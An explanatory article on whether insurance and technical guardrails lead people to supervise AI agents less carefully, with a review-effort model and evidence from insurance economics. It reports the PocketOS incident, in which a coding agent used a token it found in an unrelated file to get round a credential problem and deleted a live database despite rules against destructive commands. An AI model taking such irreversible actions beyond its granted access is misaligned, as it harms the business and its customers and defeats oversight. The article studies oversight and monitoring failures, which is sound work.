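# Whether insurance and safeguards make people supervise AI agents less carefully

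## The question, the people involved and the terms

AI agents are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or spending money. Companies that use them usually have a person, the reviewer, who approves, watches or checks those actions. Two kinds of protection increasingly supplement this review: insurance, which pays for some losses after they occur, and technical safeguards, which stop some harmful actions before they take effect. Researchers in older fields, from motor insurance to aviation, have long asked whether protection makes people less careful, and the same question now arises for people who supervise agents.

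### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small American company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in a separate test copy of the system when it hit a mismatch in login credentials. It searched for a way round the problem and found, in an unrelated file, an access token that Crane had created for managing web domains. The token gave full control of PocketOS's account at Railway, its cloud host. The agent then used a single command, which took nine seconds, to delete a storage volume that held both the live data and the backups.

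On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. By Monday Railway had recovered the missing data, as Farrant reported in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (2026).

At the time, Cursor offered three settings: run commands in an isolated environment, ask every time, or run everything. Crane does not state which one PocketOS used. Under "ask every time", somebody would have seen a command containing the word "volumeDelete" before it ran, but might not have stopped it. The agent's later explanation attributes the deletion to a guess that it would affect only staging, and a hurried reviewer could have made the same guess.

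Several safeguards failed to prevent the deletion. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so that customers could undo a mistake, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted them immediately. Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company has since extended the delay to that interface. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious. Some critics said PocketOS had allowed the agent too much access. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it".

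Part of the cost fell immediately on the rental firms, which had no say in how PocketOS supervised its agent. None of these accounts mentions insurance. If PocketOS had held a cyber policy, it might not have paid. Cyber policies assume an intruder, and an agent with valid credentials is not one, a difficulty that Salangsang (2026) calls "the PocketOS problem" in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the same difficulty and suggests that other policies might suit some of these losses better, such as technology errors-and-omissions cover, which insures against failures in a technology product or service. Salangsang also warns that even where cyber insurers now explicitly include AI in their policies, a programme with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.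 A company may therefore have less protection than it believes, but its managers will relax supervision according to the cover they think they have.

### Three ways to supervise an agent

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines one as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. This ability to act is what matters for supervision, because an agent's action may have taken effect before anyone reads about it, whereas a chatbot's answer does nothing until someone uses it.

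A reviewer can *approve each action*. The agent stops before anything consequential and waits for a yes or no. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began this way. According to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, it could read files freely but had to ask before changing code or systems, and users could grant standing permission for routine tasks.

A reviewer can instead *watch and interrupt*, letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic found that Claude Code users tend to move towards this approach as they gain experience. It argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without approving every step.

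Or the reviewer can *check results afterwards*. Engineers at Nuro, which runs research agents overnight, find finished code changes waiting for review in the morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Which of these can work depends on how fast the action is and whether anyone can undo it. A nine-second deletion is over before anyone can interrupt it. Checking afterwards would have been too late for PocketOS under Railway's old rules, but with the 48-hour delay, a check the next morning would have been enough. Approval in advance is the only one of the three that works when an action is both fast and irreversible, and it is the most demanding for the reviewer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an approver has to assess each decision as an expert in the task while also keeping track of the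 agent's plan, earlier actions and current state. Review effort is the time and attention a reviewer gives to an action before it takes effect or to its result afterwards.

### What guardrails and insurance do

A guardrail is a technical measure that blocks, limits or flags an agent's actions. A written instruction to the agent is weaker. Crane wrote that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing" after an agent ran a destructive command despite explicit rules against such commands.

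Cursor's *Run Modes*, which covers the tool as it stood in late 2026, describes several guardrails that work together. An allowlist names the actions that may run without the user's approval. A classifier, which is a second, smaller AI model, judges riskier actions and allows or blocks them. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach or damage. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, notes that a program inside one usually has restricted access to the file system and the network. By default, Cursor's sandbox lets commands contact only approved network addresses. Railway's is not among them, so in the recommended mode the command that destroyed PocketOS's data would today go to the classifier, unless PocketOS had put the command on its allowlist. The classifier might block it, but Cursor warns that the classifier sometimes allows actions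 it should block and blocks actions it should allow.

Insurance shifts the cost of an action to the insurer without changing the action itself, though insurers seldom take on the whole cost. A deductible is the part of each loss that the insured pays before the insurer pays anything. NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, tells buyers of health insurance that a lower deductible often means a higher premium. Under coinsurance, the insured pays a fixed percentage of each loss. Kunreuther (1998), in *Paying the Price*, defines it as an arrangement in which the two sides share all covered losses in a proportion agreed in advance.

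Deductibles and coinsurance divide losses differently. Suppose one company has a $20,000 deductible and another has 20% coinsurance. On a $10,000 loss, the first company pays everything and the second pays $2,000. On a $100,000 loss, each pays $20,000. On a $1 million loss, the first still pays $20,000, while the second pays $200,000. The retained share is the fraction of the loss that the insured pays. As the loss grows from $10,000 to $1 million, the retained share falls from 100% to 2% with the deductible and stays at 20% with coinsurance.

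### Three routes from protection to less care

Moral hazard is a fall in care, or a rise in risk-taking, because another party will bear part of the loss. For example, a firm might let an agent pay suppliers and have its bookkeeper check every payment. The firm then buys insurance against misdirected payments and tells the bookkeeper to check only those above $5,000. The agent is as likely to misdirect a payment as before, but each mistake now costs the firm less, so checking is worth less to it. Moral hazard does not require an insurance contract, because losses can fall on others without one. PocketOS's customers bore part of the loss from its agent without having agreed to do so.

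People may also supervise less carefully because harm seems less likely or less severe, which is called risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect. For example, a developer might learn that the cloud host now keeps deleted databases for 48 hours, and start approving the agent's database commands after a glance. The developer's company would still bear the whole loss if something went wrong, but the developer now thinks the danger is smaller. That belief may be right, or it may be badly wrong, because being able to restore a database doesn't help if the agent sends data to a stranger.

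People can also become less careful without deciding to. Suppose a manager reads each refund email that an agent drafts before it goes out. The first four hundred are fine, and by then the manager is no longer taking in the text, so he or she misses that number 401 promises a customer ten times the right amount. Automation complacency is this decline in attention to a machine that usually works. Mitchell and colleagues trace the problem to work on automation from the 1980s, and argue that people lose the ability to engage effectively with systems that rarely need them. In approval fatigue, a related problem, the reviewer approves with little attention because there are so many requests, whether or not the agent is reliable.

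Distinguishing the routes matters because a remedy for one may do little for another. A higher deductible gives the firm in the payments example a reason to restore the old checks, but it is unlikely to help the manager with the refund emails, who already believes the checking is being done. The routes also differ by type of protection. Insurance by itself does not make an agent err less often, so it gives a reviewer no new reason to grow complacent. A guardrail can weaken review in two ways, because the reviewer feels safer and also sees fewer of the errors that used to keep them alert.

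### Less review is not the same as more harm

When people review less after a protection is introduced, whether the protection has backfired depends on what the review was stopping and whether something else now stops it.

Anthropic tested this before it replaced approval prompts with an automatic checker as the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped one approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands. The checker blocked 937 of the same commands, and the testers stopped only 6 that it let through. The catch rate, meaning the share of harmful actions stopped, was therefore 13.6% for the testers and 89% for the checker.

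By those figures, 910 dangerous commands get past the testers alone, 110 get past the testers and checker together, and 116 get past the checker if the testers stop reading altogether. The checker therefore prevents 800 dangerous commands if the testers review as carefully as before, and 794, almost nine tenths of the original 910, if they stop. The offset is the share of a protection's benefit that people lose by taking less care. Here it is 6 in 800, or less than 1%.

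The result shows only what happened in that test. Anthropic sells the product, the testers were not working on their own projects, and the commands were obviously dangerous. In other settings, a careful specialist might stop 90 of every 100 harmful actions and a checker only 50. If the specialist then relies entirely on the checker, the number that get through rises from 10 to 50. The checker is more likely to make things worse in this way when an action looks ordinary and only someone who knows the business can see what is wrong with it. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, the kind of system PocketOS lost.

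Insurance does not replace lost review in this way, because it pays for losses without preventing them. If being insured leads people to review less, and their reviews were catching problems, more harm will occur unless the insurer also requires better guardrails. If reviewers were already approving everything unread, there was little protection to lose.

### The insured company is usually not the reviewer

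A business insurance policy is held by an organisation, but the reviewer who approves an AI agent's actions is usually an employee, who doesn't pay the premium or the deductible and receives nothing when the insurer settles a claim. After a mistake, the reviewer might lose a weekend to repairs, a manager's good opinion or perhaps the job, and the policy mostly doesn't cover these losses. Many reviewers will not know that a policy exists.

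Insurance therefore changes review only if the company passes its effect on to reviewers. It can do so by giving each reviewer more agents to supervise or less time for each, by taking mistakes less seriously, or by changing the agents' settings. Settings are easy to change centrally. Cursor lets administrators decide which modes their users may choose, and Garner Health, one of Anthropic's customers, made the automatic checker the default for all 550 of its employees. Nothing suggests that insurance prompted that decision, but a company that felt well insured could loosen its settings in the same way, and the agent would then ask reviewers for approval less often.

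In a very small firm, the person who benefits from the insurance may also be the one who supervises the agent. Crane founded PocketOS, created the token himself and spent his own Saturday on the repairs. A policy that paid for the loss would have changed the stakes for him, and he also decided how closely to watch the agent. In a company with thousands of developers, the person who negotiates the insurance may never meet anyone who approves an agent's commands. Reviewers do see guardrails at work every day, if only because they get fewer approval prompts. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in its own internal use. Other things being equal, a new guardrail should affect reviewers' behaviour sooner than a new insurance policy.

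Insurance can also give a company's managers a reason to demand more review than before. An insurer may include a monitoring covenant, which is the company's promise to supervise the agent in a stated way, and make cover or price depend on it. Morgan Lewis already advises policyholders to keep logs of an agent's instructions, permissions and decisions, and of human approvals, because a dispute over cover will depend on the facts of the incident.

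## Working out how protection changes the effort a reviewer chooses

When a company's staff review an agent's actions, each extra minute of review adds to what the company pays for their time and reduces what it pays for the harm they miss. Insurance and guardrails change the point at which another minute stops being worthwhile. The small model below, created for this reference, illustrates by how much. Its numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

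### A model of one reviewer and one action

An agent asks permission for an action, and the reviewer spends *e* minutes on it before answering. The model has six other quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | Cost of one minute of review | $1 |
| *p* | Probability that the action is harmful | 1 in 1,000 |
| *L* | Loss if a harmful action goes ahead | $50,000 |
| *k* | Speed at which review finds problems | 0.5 per minute |
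| *g* | Share of harmful actions that a guardrail stops | 0 with no guardrail |
| *s* | Retained share of the loss | 1 with no insurance |

For now, we treat the reviewer and the company as one party. The share of a loss they retain, *s*, is 0.2 if insurance pays 80%, and it also falls below 1 when customers bear part of the loss.

With neither review nor a guardrail, the expected harm from an action is *p* times *L*, or $50. A guardrail cuts this to p(1 − g)L. Review then misses a fraction exp(−ke) of the harmful actions that remain. With *k* at 0.5, each extra minute catches about 39% of whatever the earlier minutes missed. The total cost to the reviewer's side is:

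c·e + s·p(1 − g)L·exp(−k·e)

Another minute is worth spending as long as it saves more than it costs. It costs *c*. It saves k·s·p(1 − g)L·exp(−k·e), an amount that shrinks as the review goes on. Setting the two equal gives the best review time:

e = (1/k) · ln( k·s·p(1 − g)L / c )

If the logarithm is negative, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the best review time is zero.

The same condition also determines the expected harm that remains after review. At the stopping point, p(1 − g)L·exp(−k·e) equals c/(k·s), which doesn't depend on the strength of the guardrail or the size of the loss. So as long as some review continues, a better guardrail shortens the review without changing the expected harm.

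Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive the same formula for people who check AI drafts. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses nearly the same model. With a better AI, reviewers spend less time checking and just as many errors get through, until the AI is good enough that checking is no longer worth the effort. Lijo credits the mathematics to Koopman's work in the 1940s and 1950s on how to divide effort when searching for a hidden target.

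### Five cases

The formula gives the following results under five kinds of protection. Expected harm includes the whole loss, whoever pays for it. The totals exclude the price of the guardrail and the insurer's overheads.

| Protection | Review time | Review cost | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 minutes | $6.44 | $2.00 | $8.44 |
| Guardrail stopping 80% | 3.2 minutes | $3.22 | $2.00 | $5.22 |
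| Insurance paying 80% | 3.2 minutes | $3.22 | $10.00 | $13.22 |
| Both of these | None | $0 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Guardrail stopping 98%, no insurance | None | $0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

The 80% guardrail and the 80% insurance each halve the review time, so an auditor who looked only at time logs could not tell them apart, but the insurance lets through five times as much harm. Out of a million actions, 1,000 are harmful, and the unprotected reviewer misses 40 of them. With either protection, the reviewer misses one in five of the harmful actions they see. Only 200 reach the reviewer with the guardrail, so 40 still get through, while all 1,000 reach the reviewer with insurance, and 200 get through.

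Review stops altogether in two of the cases. With the 98% guardrail, the remaining risk is $1 an action, too little to justify even a minute's attention, so the company is right to stop. With the weaker guardrail and insurance together, review would still be worthwhile, but the company stops because it bears only a fifth of the loss, and the total cost rises from $5.22 to $10. Adding the same insurance to the 98% guardrail would do no harm, because the company has already stopped reviewing.

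The guardrail has to stop 96% of harmful actions before it reduces harm at all. Below that level, its only benefit is saving the reviewer time. The total cost still falls steadily, from $8.44 with no guardrail to $2 with one that stops 96%. But a company that bought the guardrail to reduce incidents might wrongly conclude that it didn't work.

Insurance raises the total because the insurer can't see how long the reviewer spends. At 3.2 minutes, the insurer expects to pay out $8 an action and has to charge at least that much. At 6.4 minutes, it would expect to pay $1.60. The company would be better off promising the longer review in return for the lower premium, but once the premium is fixed, it has an incentive to break the promise. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker made the general argument in 1972. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes their explanation that insurance usually discourages people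 from protecting themselves, because it narrows the gap between having an accident and not having one. If the insurer can observe precautions and price them, that incentive to relax weakens or disappears.

The extra $4.78 is therefore the cost of hidden review. The company may still want insurance, because one $50,000 loss may hurt it more than many small premiums that add up to the same sum. The model doesn't include that benefit.

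### Why the offset is full, and when it is partial

If the reviewer had kept spending 6.4 minutes after the 80% guardrail was added, harm would have fallen from $2 to $0.40. Because the reviewer spends less time, harm stays at $2. The offset, which is the share of the guardrail's benefit lost to reduced care, is therefore 100%. With the 98% guardrail, harm would have fallen to $0.04 if review time had not changed, but it falls only to $1, so the offset is 49%.

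The full offset depends on the exponential curve, in which each minute of review catches the same proportion of the remaining harm. A reviewer stops when the harm another minute would prevent is worth only as much as the time it takes. Because the proportion is fixed, the reviewer stops at the same amount of remaining harm, however much there was to begin with.

Research on visual search gives some reason to expect an exponential curve. On the website Serious Science, a vision researcher describes a theory of "amnesiac search", proposed with Todd Horowitz, in which people look around at random without keeping track of what they have already seen. It is like looking for a black ball by drawing balls from a bowl and putting each one back. The chance of still not having found it shrinks by the same proportion with every draw, so the curve is exponential. Reviewers of agents may follow another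 curve, though, because reading a database command is a different task from looking for a shape on a screen.

Reviewers often find the easy problems early, so each further minute catches a smaller share of what remains. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses such a curve as an alternative to the exponential, with the fraction missed equal to 1/(1 + k·e). With the same assumed numbers, the unprotected reviewer spends 8 minutes and lets $10 of harm through. The 80% guardrail cuts the review to 2.5 minutes and the harm to $4.47. Unchanged review would have cut the harm to $2, so the shorter review offsets 31% of the possible reduction. The offset is only partial because the reviewer gives up the late, unproductive minutes first. Insurance still raises harm on this curve, from $10 to about $22.

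Some problems may be impossible to see however long the reviewer looks, and Bartolucci and Vivo allow for this by setting a minimum miss rate. Suppose that 10% of harmful actions look just like ordinary ones. Without protection, harm is then $7 an action, of which $5 comes from actions that no review would catch. A guardrail that stops 80% of harmful actions, whether or not a reviewer could spot them, reduces the total to $3, even though the reviewer spends roughly half as much time. The offset is 29%. Guardrails are most valuable against errors people can't see, because less careful review doesn't let any more of those errors through.

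The offset can also exceed 100%. For example, a reviewer might have a ten-minute checklist on which each minute costs $1 and catches a different tenth of the possible problems. Without protection, each minute prevents $5 of expected harm, so the reviewer completes the list and no harm gets through. A guardrail that stops 90% of harmful actions reduces that benefit to $0.50, less than the minute costs. The reviewer abandons the list, and expected harm rises from zero to $5. The total cost of review and harm still falls from $10 to $5, so the company is better off despite the added harm. If the harm falls on its customers, they are worse off.

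Which of these curves applies has to be measured. *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations* (Hause, 2006) shows that a single coefficient of diminishing returns can measure how much of a small safety improvement people offset by taking less care. It also finds that the relative size of the offset grows with people's aversion to risk. For agents, the closest thing to such a measurement comes from AI reviewers. Lijo had one AI model check financial briefs written by another, some of which contained one planted error. The reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one look at the source figures, 48% with three looks and all of them with nine. An exponential curve fitted these results slightly better than a straight line.

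The AI reviewer, however, changed its effort abruptly. When told the drafts' true error rate, it made either no checks or all nine in 96% of reviews. It switched between error rates of 2% and 5%, close to the 4.5% at which a full check broke even under the costs in its instructions. As guardrails improve, a reviewer like this keeps checking everything until the remaining risk falls below a threshold, then stops checking without warning. It is unknown whether people behave this way, and Lijo's reviewer was told its costs explicitly, which human reviewers seldom are.

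### Protection that makes review cheaper or better

Some protections work by helping the reviewer. Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, distinguish safety devices that make a loss smaller from those that make it less likely. The first kind always leads people to take less care, while the second can lead them to take more or less. For example, better brakes may make a driver's attention more useful, while a rumble strip at the edge of the road makes it less important for the driver to be rested.

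Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions shrinks the loss. Suppose such a feature cuts *L* from $50,000 to $10,000. The formula gives 3.2 minutes of review and $2 of harm, the same as for the 80% guardrail, but 200 harmful actions per million now go ahead instead of 40, each causing a fifth of the loss. A company would see a fivefold increase if it counted incidents but no change if it added up losses.

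A guardrail that highlights the dangerous part of a command, or states in plain words what it will delete, makes review easier, which raises *k* in the model. Doubling *k* to 1 for the unprotected reviewer cuts the review from 6.4 to 3.9 minutes and halves the harm to $1. The total cost of $4.91 is lower than with the guardrail that blocks 80% of harmful actions. The same improvement makes reviewing worthwhile again for a company that stopped because it had both the weak guardrail and the insurance. Its review time rises from zero to 0.7 minutes, and harm falls from $10 to $5. Lijo reaches the same conclusion for AI drafts. As long as people keep checking, a more accurate AI speeds up the work, but it takes easier checking to reduce the errors that remain.

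Reviewers' effort also depends on how much other work is waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo treat review as a queue, in which time spent on one output delays everything behind it. When the queue is long, each minute of review delays more work, so reviewers rationally check less. In one of their worked examples, risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and reviewers raise the minimum chance of error at which they check a draft from 11% to 33%.

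A guardrail that removes many routine requests can reverse this. If the 80% guardrail also clears enough of the queue to halve the cost of a minute of review to $0.50, the reviewer spends 4.6 minutes on each remaining action instead of 3.2, and harm falls to $1. That benefit disappears if the company uses the freed time to assign each reviewer more agents.

### Giving the agent riskier work

So far we have assumed that the agent's work stays the same. A company can also offset added safety by letting the agent do more dangerous things, even if every reviewer is as careful as before. For example, it might keep an agent out of the live database for a year, then install a guardrail and give it access.

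In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell (2024) works out when this response cancels the added safety. In the post's example, an AI lab decides how capable a system to deploy, *C*, given the amount of safety work others have done, *S*. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−C/S), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. The lab's payoff is zero if there is a catastrophe and C + v otherwise, where *v* is how much better the lab thinks it is to have no AI at all than to suffer the catastrophe. The lab's expected payoff is largest when *C* equals S − v, provided that S − v is above zero.

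If *v* is zero, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 37% regardless of the amount of safety work. Doubling safety work halves the danger of each unit of capability, but the lab then doubles capability, which fully offsets the benefit. If *v* is positive, added safety work makes catastrophe more likely. For example, when *v* is 1, raising safety work (*S*) from 2 to 4 leads the lab to raise capability (*C*) from 1 to 3, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 61% to 47%. The offset is partial only if *v* is negative, meaning the lab would prefer catastrophe to having no AI.

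Making aircraft safe enough to use led to more crashes in total, because nobody would fly if aircraft crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes. Further improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers had little to gain from more reckless flying.

The size of the offset depends on how much people are holding back. The severe results assume that more capability always brings more benefit, so Trammell adds a ceiling beyond which more capability is useless. If the ceiling in the numerical example is 1, the lab has already reached it when *S* is 2. Raising *S* to 4 then leaves *C* unchanged, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 61% to 78%. Trammell concludes that the offset should be more than full when two conditions hold: going without the technology is better than the disaster, and fear of the disaster keeps use far below what people would otherwise choose.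 Trammell thinks the offset is usually only partial, because the second condition often fails and because people take time to respond.

A reader of the post objected that AI developers were showing little restraint for safety work to undo. Trammell agreed that this was probably true at the time but expected it to change as systems became more powerful.

For a company with an agent, the first condition nearly always holds, since doing a task by hand is better than losing the database. The second varies from company to company and is fairly easy to check. If managers withhold valuable tasks from the agent purely because of the danger, a new guardrail will probably lead them to hand some of those tasks over, and total harm may go up. If the agent already does everything useful, the guardrail can only make that work safer. Someone who measured only review time would not see that managers were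 giving the agent more tasks.

### What the model leaves out

The reviewer in the model knows exactly how strong the guardrail is. Suppose instead that a guardrail stops 80% of harmful actions and the company believes it stops 98%. The company drops review, and expected harm rises to $10 an action, five times what it was with no guardrail. The total cost is also higher than with no guardrail. A mistaken belief can therefore increase harm as much as insurance does, because a company that thinks its agent is five times as safe as it is will review exactly as little as one whose insurer pays 80% of losses.

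Trammell points out that the error that matters is misjudging how much a guardrail reduces the danger. Someone who always thinks the danger is half its true size will let too much harm through both before and after a new guardrail, but the guardrail doesn't make the error worse. Someone who overrates the guardrail can cut back on review so much that harm rises when it would otherwise have fallen. Someone who underrates it does some unnecessary review, which lowers harm. If the reviewer thinks the 80% guardrail stops only half of harmful actions, harm falls from $2 to $0.80.

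One part of Lijo's experiment tested misplaced trust by telling the AI reviewer that 3% of the drafts contained an error when 30% did. The reviewer made about seven fewer checks out of nine than when it was given the true rate, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing.

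Human attention also fades, but the model holds *k* constant. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guardrail that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second provides more oversight but a worse outcome, because each request uses up attention. If tiredness cut *k* from 0.5 to 0.1, a reviewer who noticed would slow down and spend 16 minutes on each action. One who didn't notice would keep spending 6.4 minutes, and expected harm would rise from $2 to about $26 with no change in logged review time. The formula describes people who choose how careful to be, so it can't predict automation complacency.

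Skill can also decline, over months instead of hours. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, models a professional firm that can pay to keep its staff practised enough to catch an AI's mistakes, and finds that insurance reduces the return on doing so. Part of the reduction comes from the insurer's margin. The rest occurs when the insurer charges the whole profession one price, so that competent firms subsidise the others, and it disappears if the insurer audits each firm. Insurance also reduces the return in the simpler model here. If lack of practice would halve *k*, preventing that is worth $5.67 an action to an uninsured company, but $2.45 to one with 80% cover at a fixed premium.

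The largest simplification is to treat the reviewer and the company as one party. Suppose a $50,000 mistake costs an employed reviewer the equivalent of $1,000 in lost weekends and reputation, or 2% of the loss, while a minute of review still costs $1 in other work left undone. Under the formula, the reviewer's best choice is to approve everything unread, which leaves expected harm at the full $50. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that in code review, skimming is a rational choice when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for someone who means to be careful. Huang and colleagues give workers and their institution separate stakes and find that small differences in the ability to spot errors can make workers switch abruptly from checking to not checking, without any bias or mistaken belief.

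Neither insurance nor a higher deductible changes that reviewer's $1,000 unless the company passes the effect on to the reviewer. So for employed reviewers, the formula is better read as describing the effort the company should want than as predicting the effort reviewers will make.

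## Estimating the effect of insurance from drivers, workers and companies

In the model above, insurance that paid 80% of losses made harm five times as great, but that result depends on assumed numbers. Economists have measured for decades how insurance changes the care that drivers, workers and employers take. Most of the effects they estimate are far smaller than the model's, and several are close to zero.

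### Care before a loss and spending after it

Generous cover can raise an insurer's costs in two ways. Drivers may drive less carefully and have more accidents, which economists call *ex ante* moral hazard. After an accident, they may also claim for a scratch they would otherwise have lived with, which is *ex post* moral hazard. Only *ex ante* moral hazard concerns how closely anyone reviews an agent. *Ex post* moral hazard would appear after the agent's mistake, for example if a company with cover for incident response hired outside investigators for a problem its own staff could have fixed.

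The best-known experiments on insurance mostly measure spending after the insured event has happened. In the RAND experiment, which began in the 1970s, researchers randomly assigned American families to health plans that charged them different shares of their medical bills. In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to decide which low-income adults could apply for public health insurance. Einav and Finkelstein, in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, conclude from such experiments that people on average use less healthcare when they pay more of the cost themselves. This finding is unusually secure because chance decided who got the better cover. But people who see a doctor more often because visits are free haven't become careless about falling ill, so we can infer little from the size of that response about how carefully people will review an AI agent's work. Einav and Finkelstein also warn that, even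 within healthcare, the experiments alone are a poor guide to spending under untried contracts.

Insurers' claims records mix the two kinds of moral hazard. A driver with a high deductible has a reason to pay for a dented door privately, so the insurer records fewer accidents even if the driving is just as bad. Jin (2023), in *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention*, argues that studies of car insurance may therefore measure how readily people claim more than how often they crash. An insurer of AI agents would have the same problem, because a company with a $20,000 deductible has no reason to report a $5,000 mistake.

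### Careless people may buy more cover

Suppose an insurer finds that companies with generous cover for agents' mistakes have twice as many losses as companies with little. The cover may have made companies careless, or companies that already knew their review was poor may have bought more cover, which economists call adverse selection. The insurer can't tell from the raw comparison which of these happened.

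Differences between drivers can also hide moral hazard. *Identifying Moral Hazard in Car Insurance Contracts* (Weisburd, 2012) points out that insurers often charge dangerous drivers more after an accident, so the people with the strongest financial reason to be careful are often the worst drivers. In Weisburd's data, a simple regression of accidents on what an accident would cost the driver showed no effect, but a method that accounted for this problem showed a substantial one.

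In 2003, Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet followed French drivers over time to try to separate what kind of driver someone is from how that person reacts to a higher premium. In France, an accident multiplied a driver's premium by 1.25, and a year without one multiplied it by 0.95. Someone paying $1,000 a year would pay $1,250 after one accident and about $1,560 after a second. The second accident adds more to the premium than the first, so a driver who responds to price should become more careful after the first. This response is hard to detect because bad drivers keep having accidents, so one accident predicts another. A study therefore needs repeated records of the same people to tell the two apart.

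Weisburd reports that the French study found no evidence of moral hazard. A first accident might also have frightened drivers into taking more care, which would have looked like moral hazard, but no such pattern appeared. However, the test relied on a modest incentive. In the example, a second accident raises the annual premium by only about $60 more than the first does, and people who ignore $60 might still respond to a policy that covers most of a large loss. Later work on French drivers by Dionne, Michaud and Dahchour did find policyholders who took more care when their contracts changed, and a 2008 Dutch study by Abbring and other colleagues also found moral hazard.

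### Drivers who had to buy insurance

When a state makes car insurance compulsory, some drivers buy it only because the law requires it, whatever they think of their own driving. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used these laws to study road deaths in the 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998.

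They estimate that the laws cut the proportion of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from 12.9%. They find that each one-point drop led to about 2% more road deaths a year. The effect remained after they accounted for miles driven, so extra driving doesn't seem to explain it. They also checked whether states passed these laws in response to a sudden rise in deaths or uninsured driving, and found no sign of it.

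The estimate is very large for so few drivers. If the 1% who became insured had previously accounted for 1% of deaths, they would have had to account for three times as many once insured. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that uninsured drivers may be riskier to begin with. If these drivers had accounted for 3% of deaths before they became insured, the increase would be two thirds, which is still a large effect to attribute to insurance.

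The results are also hard to reconcile. The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, so if each point raises deaths by 2%, the laws should have raised deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia estimate the laws' effect on deaths directly, they find a fall over the whole period and a rise in a four-year window around each law, neither statistically significant. They argue that drivers who stayed uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law, which would hide some of the harm. The main estimate is also not statistically significant in the four-year window, although that window leaves out two thirds of the data. The study is better evidence that the effect exists than that it is as large as 2% per point.

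Drivers can also be protected without buying more insurance. Some states adopted no-fault rules, which limit a victim's right to sue the driver who caused the accident. Cohen and Dehejia separate the effect of these rules from that of compulsory insurance, which states often introduced at the same time, and estimate that the no-fault rules raised traffic deaths by about 6%. Earlier studies had variously found an increase, a decrease or no effect. If the 6% estimate is right, a company whose contracts cap what customers can recover after an agent's mistake may have less reason to review the agent's work, much as if it had bought insurance.

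### Employees whose employer paid for their insurance

People who review agents at work rarely choose their company's insurance. Weisburd studied drivers who hadn't chosen theirs. They all worked at the same site of a large Israeli company between 2001 and 2008 and drove their own cars. The employer gave free car insurance to staff under a collective agreement, while staff on individual contracts had to buy their own. The study compares 755 employees who had the free cover with 290 who bought private cover from the same insurer, using 5,472 policies.

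An accident cost employees with the free policy $115 less, on average, than it cost privately insured colleagues. Those with the free policy paid an average deductible of $120. Privately insured employees paid $160, and the insurer then raised their next premium by 10%, or by 30% if they had also had an accident the year before, which brought their average cost to $235. From the second year onwards, there was a collision under 18.4% of the free policies, compared with 15.2% of the private ones. After adjusting for differences such as sex, commute and type of car, Weisburd estimates that each $100 off the cost of an accident raised the chance of having one by 3.4 percentage points. The standard error is 1.4 points, so the true increase could plausibly be below 1 point or as high as 6.

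*Identifying moral hazard in car insurance contracts* (2015), the journal version published three years later, halves the estimate to 1.7 percentage points per $100 but raises the average discount from $115 to $235. Multiplying the estimate by the discount gives about the same result in both versions: free cover raised the chance of a collision by about 4 percentage points, roughly a quarter of the average rate of 16.3%. The versions differ mainly in how large a discount produced that change. The $235 discount equals the full cost of an accident to a privately insured employee in the earlier version, which suggests that the published analysis treats employees with free cover as paying nothing for an accident.

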